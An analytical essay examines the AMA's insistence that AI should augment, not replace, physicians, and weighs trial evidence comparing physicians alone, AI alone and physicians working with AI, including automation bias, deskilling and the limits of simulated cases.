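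The delegates' debate was blunter than the text they adopted. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, quotes Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, on a program that misread a patient's lab results. The program mistook a hemoglobin level of 11.2 for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. A physician glancing at the lab sheet would probably have caught the error, but so would a simple automatic check of the units. The story is therefore a better argument for testing software than for having a physician look at every result.

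Leanna Knight, a delegate for residents and fellows, worried that vulnerable patients would get "algorithmic care" while others saw a physician. She also told the House that "we have all made huge sacrifices to become a physician". Physicians have a professional interest in this dispute, and it would be strange if their association ignored it. The AMA says the rules are for patients. Whyte said in June that patients deserve care guided by a physician "who understands their individual needs". Both motives can be sincere, but they conflict if a machine turns out to serve some patients better. A term that rules out replacement from the start is poorly suited to investigating whether it does.

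The AMA also published frameworks outside the House's meetings, including one on the role of physicians that it released in August with the Digital Medicine Society. In that framework, Owens reported, the AMA argued that physicians' tasks will change but their responsibilities will stay "remarkably stable". Those responsibilities include human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of the technology.

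Whyte defended this position against the prediction in a *JAMA* article that autonomous AI would be ready for some medical work by 2030. He said he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. This reply would preserve the claim that AI can't replace physicians, but only by making it untestable. If a task stops being medicine once software can do it, then nothing software did could count as replacing a physician. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Abramoff's argument for accepting liability, which was that IDx-DR does what a specialist does.

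### Earning authority and never replacing physicians

In October the AMA issued a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. Bruce (2026) reported in Becker's Hospital Review that the framework requires AI to "earn clinical authority through evidence" and includes four questions to guide decisions about liability and licensure.

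The idea that AI can earn authority through evidence is hard to reconcile with the rule that AI must never replace physicians. It implies that some possible evidence would be enough, but under the rule no evidence could justify replacing a physician. Anyone who holds both views has to explain what the earned authority would allow AI to do.

One possible answer is to let AI do specific tasks on its own, such as reading retinal images or renewing blood pressure prescriptions, once evidence supports it, while a physician remains responsible for the patient. This position is coherent and matches the June resolution fairly well. But it means that AI may replace physicians at one task after another as the evidence comes in, which the AMA rarely says. If physicians eventually made none of the decisions, they would supervise the patient's care in name only.

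The other solution is to limit "never" to the present. Whyte came close to this when he told Owens that "as it is today", physicians have to be in the loop. Evidence could overturn that claim, which is easier to defend than a permanent rule.

Utah's pilot already applies a version of earned authority by having its first 250 renewals reviewed. Even if all 250 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), or about 120 errors in 10,000 later renewals. That many reviews may be enough for a drug where mistakes are harmless, but it isn't nearly enough for a blood thinner. To take its October principle seriously, the AMA would have to say how many cases each kind of task requires. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper that considered a similar idea, assessing devices with generative AI much as physicians are assessed.

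### A goal worded as a description

The best defense of "augmented intelligence" is that the AMA is stating a goal. On this view, IDx-DR, which works without a physician, doesn't discredit the term, just as a prison that fails to reform its inmates doesn't discredit the term "correctional facility." People who use such terms understand that they describe a purpose, which may not be met. A profession is entitled to say what it wants from a technology, and to choose words that remind engineers of it.

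The goal itself is respectable. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology lab at Northwestern University, argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" and not AI doctors, even though the field is "racing toward fully autonomous systems". An autonomous system wouldn't refute this argument, because the commentary acknowledges at the start that people are building them. Ehrenfeld could make the same argument.

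But the defense works only for systems designed to assist. Reforming inmates may still be a prison's purpose even if the prison fails to do it. Abramoff built IDx-DR to read photographs without a specialist, so it was not meant to assist one. The term expresses a goal of the AMA, which didn't design the software.

In the 2019 letter, the AMA wrote that machines "should be designed to complement humans", a goal that a developer could accept or reject. The House's current policy on payment and liability, which Tyroch reprints, instead states as fact that AI "is designed to enhance" human intelligence, not to replace it. That is a claim about AI in general, and it is false of some of the autonomous systems that the same policy regulates.

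The critics therefore have the stronger argument about the word, though this doesn't make them right about who should make the decisions. "AI should augment physicians" would express everything Ehrenfeld wants and still let people ask whether a particular product does so. The delegates seem to have noticed the problem too, since the resolution they adopted in June calls for a study of "autonomous and semiautonomous augmented and/or artificial intelligence", according to Awesome Capital.

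## Whether physicians with AI do better than AI alone

In 2018 Ehrenfeld predicted that a clinician and AI together would outperform either one alone. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser on health policy, predicted nearly the reverse in an essay that appeared online in August 2026 in *JAMA*, a journal the AMA publishes. He wrote it with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, Khosla's son Neal and Abe Baker-Butler.

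### The case for AI alone

The four argue that large language models already match or beat physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic diseases. Owens says their forecast of autonomous AI by 2030, which Whyte was answering, covers "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work. The four also claim that once AI alone is consistently better than a physician alone, adding the physician makes care worse.

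Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes much of their evidence:

- Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, went through 159 simulated consultations. Physicians rated the way it drew out patients' complaints favorably 97% of the time, against 50% for human physicians.
- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists managed 15.9% on 302 of them.
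- An early version of Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, and its cost per case was 19.1% lower.
- In a 2023 randomized trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice assistant reached the best dose in a median of 15 days. Under standard care it took more than 56.

These studies compare AI with physicians working without it, so they don't show that a physician makes AI worse. The authors base that claim on pooled experiments, discussed below, and on chess. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone were better than the best teams of people and programs. If medicine goes the same way, "augmented intelligence" will describe a temporary stage. But in chess the person and the program both see the whole board, while a physician may know things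 about a patient that haven't been entered into the software.

Like Ehrenfeld, the Khoslas have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which his son Neal runs. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a separate opinion piece written with Emanuel, Vinod Khosla disclosed that doctors supervise AI assistants at Curai. If regulators stopped requiring that supervision, Curai could presumably cut a large expense.

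The authors state their conclusion more cautiously than the headlines do. They write that it is "unsettling but seems probable", as quoted by epocrates, and concede that most of the evidence comes from simulations. They also cite a few recent studies in which physicians did as well as AI or better, for example on cases with atypical features.

### Whyte, Kennedy and the six physician groups

Whyte also replied for the AMA in *Wired*. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports his objection that some of the studies were simulations, not blinded experiments. He saw potential in the tools only within a care plan that a physician governs. *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same article, adds that he thought some of the studies contradicted the authors' conclusion. Emanuel answered that the prediction was about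 AI four years from now, when it would be far more advanced.

Whyte is right about the simulations, but much of the evidence that AI helps physicians also comes from simulated cases. Emanuel's answer reasonably defends a forecast, but it doesn't give hospitals a reason to remove physicians today.

Whyte also asked Owens whether anyone who went to an emergency room with chest pain would want to be "treated by an LLM". Probably few would, but the authors' claim is about cognitive work, and chest pain calls for an examination, a heart tracing and sometimes a procedure.

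The dispute became political on September 29, 2026, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spoke in Washington at the Make America Healthy Again Summit, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor. He said AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which a physician with six minutes can't read. Kennedy also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI.

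The next day the AMA and five other physicians' organizations, including the American College of Physicians, issued a joint statement that named no one. They wrote that describing AI as inherently better informed than physicians would "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients’ trust", and that physicians evaluate patients in context and take responsibility for the care they give. The American College of Physicians published it as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), which uses the AMA's preferred term in its title.

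Kennedy is probably right that software can read more of a long record in six minutes than a physician can. But using AI for a second opinion supports pairing physicians with AI, which the six groups also favor. Emanuel disagrees with Kennedy's claim that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny". He told Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, that AI aggregates the medical literature, so people who consult it are getting medical expertise.

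### When adding a physician helps

Ehrenfeld predicts that a physician with AI will do better than either a physician or AI alone, which is called *complementarity*. Whether this happens depends on how often the physician corrects the AI's mistakes and how often the physician replaces its right answers with wrong ones.

Suppose AI alone is right in a share *a* of cases. A physician reviews every answer, corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors, and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its right answers. Physician with AI is then right in this share of cases:

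*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Take a physician who corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its right answers. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the physician fixes 40 of its 100 errors but spoils 90 right answers. The pair scores 85%, which is worse than the AI's 90%. If the AI is right in only 600 cases, the same physician fixes 160 errors and spoils 60 right answers, so the pair scores 70% and the AI alone 60%. (This is complementarity only if the physician alone would score below 70%.)

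The physician helps as long as *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *w*), which here is 80%. So if the software improves enough, a physician who has gotten no worse can go from helping to harming. If the AI were right 99% of the time, this physician would have to spoil fewer than about one in 250 of its right answers to help.

That is the best argument for Emanuel and his coauthors, but it assumes that all errors matter equally. If the 40 errors the physician fixed were missed heart attacks and the 90 errors the physician introduced led only to unnecessary scans, most patients would choose the physician-AI pair that scored 85%. The argument also assumes that physicians don't learn to override the software less often as it improves.

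The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz makes the opposing case in Knowable Magazine. He imagines software that finds 95% of the lung nodules on a scan and radiologists who find 90%. If the radiologists' misses were unrelated to the software's, they would find nine-tenths of the 5% it missed, bringing the combined total to as much as 99.5%. But the radiologists would also add their own false alarms.

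### What the comparisons found

Two of the most prominent studies of 2026 each leave out one of the three arrangements. In October, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

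In the 2025 version of the study, which Emanuel and his coauthors cited, the physicians had no reference materials. The new figures suggest that the lack of these materials explains some of the gap, but less than a quarter. A bigger problem is that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft didn't test. The study compared AI alone with physicians alone, so a physician using MAI-DxO might have scored above or below 83%. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

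In the Swedish mammography trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists with or without AI (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. This is some of the best evidence for AI as an assistant, because the patients were real and the researchers followed them until the next screening. But the trial had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

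Studies that compare physicians alone, AI alone and physicians with AI are smaller, and most used written cases. The best known is by Goh and colleagues (2024). Its senior author, Jonathan Chen, also wrote the 2017 article that Ehrenfeld's prediction echoed. The researchers gave 50 physicians up to six cases and randomly chose half of them to use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

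That year Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working separately. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better, as the formula would predict. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they are limited evidence about current models. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

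In newer trials, physicians with AI have compared more favorably with AI alone. Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 physicians on cases about how to manage a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a clinician and an AI each assessed a case, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

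Physicians seem to get more out of AI when the collaboration is well designed, but neither trial found that they did better than the AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, treats results like these as a challenge to the "fundamental theorem of informatics". But Charles Friedman, who proposed the theorem in 2009, claimed only that a person using an information resource does better than the same person without it. The newer trials support that claim, but not Ehrenfeld's further claim that physicians with AI do better than AI alone.

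In their later defense of the essay, which Wachter (2026) printed in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely most on a study of real patients. In that study, Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic, where an AI interviewed patients by chat and recommended treatment. Physicians with access to those recommendations then made the final decision. Reviewers rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions.

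Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that physicians made the AI's care worse. The study can't establish this, because the researchers didn't know whether the physicians had read the AI's recommendations. In some of the "physician with AI" visits, the physician may have decided without the AI. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the study included only visits in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a physician's final decision is an improvement.

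### Whether the physician catches the errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rates were 80% and 20%.

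These figures fit the formula above. The supposed AI was right 70% of the time. With its help, the most experienced radiologists would score about 71%, roughly a point higher than the AI alone, and the least experienced would score about 62%, eight points lower than the AI alone.

However, automation bias alone can't make the pair worse than AI alone, because a physician who accepted every suggestion would score the same as the AI. The pair can do worse only if the physician also rejects good advice. Emanuel and his coauthors attribute this to "algorithm aversion", a distrust of algorithms that is strongest among experts. They say about three-quarters of studies on the topic have found it. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment showed automation bias, but they also gave wrong ratings in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right.

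Nina Kottler, a radiologist at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that hospitals should track how often each radiologist agrees with the software. If the software is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts 99 of every 100 results, somebody should talk to them. This is a sensible check, but it only catches physicians who agree too often. It would miss a radiologist who accepts 95 of every 100 results but accepts some that are wrong and rejects some that are correct.

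Physicians may also become worse at catching errors over time if relying on AI erodes their own skills, which is called *deskilling*. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied this at four Polish centers that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the centers introduced it and some after. Physicians found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

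The study wasn't randomized, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop. If reliance on AI caused it, patients could still benefit overall, because an analysis of 43 trials found that physicians detect more polyps when they use AI during colonoscopies. But patients would be worse off when the software was unavailable, or when it missed something the physician would once have noticed. Hospitals that want a physician as a safeguard would then have to make physicians do some procedures without AI, and accept somewhat worse results in those procedures.

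### What simulated cases leave out

In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and written them down. Even in Microsoft's simulation, where the AI had to ask for each finding, it didn't have to feel an abdomen or notice a limp. In an April 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 model did better than physicians on records of 76 real emergency cases. The nosebleed patient's wobble would have been missing from such a record, and Narang (2026) warns in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that text-based tasks like these leave out what physicians see and hear.

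Patients also leave things out. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls a case from medical school. Chida saw a woman with abdominal pain and decided that she had irritable bowel syndrome. The supervising physician noticed that the woman was looking at the floor and asked what was worrying her. She said that her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer, and she feared she had it too. The supervisor also thought irritable bowel syndrome was most likely, so a study that scored only the diagnosis would have rated the student and supervisor equally.

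People disagree about whether AI can draw out such information by itself. In an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), chatbots given written cases identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who described the same cases to the chatbots identified one less than 35% of the time. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were passing on somebody else's symptoms. They argue that a person with the worst headache of their life would say so, whereas a participant reading about it might type "bad headache".

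They have a point, but their counterevidence has a similar weakness. AMIE's patients were actors, who also described symptoms they didn't have. The urgent care study is better evidence because its patients were real, but they had common complaints such as urinary symptoms. Robert Wachter, the physician who published the exchange, expects AI to solve this problem eventually. He disagrees with Emanuel about how much physicians contribute beyond diagnosis and treatment, and about whether patients will keep valuing that contribution.

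Simulated cases usually have a right answer, but Ehrenfeld has pointed out that the answer for a real patient can depend on what the patient wants. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on the 2024 GPT-4 trial, argue that clinicians must remain responsible for weighing a patient's circumstances and for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes. Better AI scores wouldn't refute this argument because it is about responsibility, not accuracy.

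A correct treatment plan also does little good if the patient can't afford the drug or stops taking it. Most of these studies end once someone makes a diagnosis or recommends a treatment. The insulin and mammography trials are more informative here because they followed patients for weeks or years.

To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign real patients to physicians alone, AI alone, or physicians with AI, and then track their health. Liability, regulatory and payment rules make the AI-alone group hard to run, because most assume that a physician is in charge. The AMA defends many of those rules, so it can't fairly treat the lack of such trials as evidence that physicians are needed. A trial may already be practical for simple tasks with clear outcomes, such as the prescription renewals in Utah.
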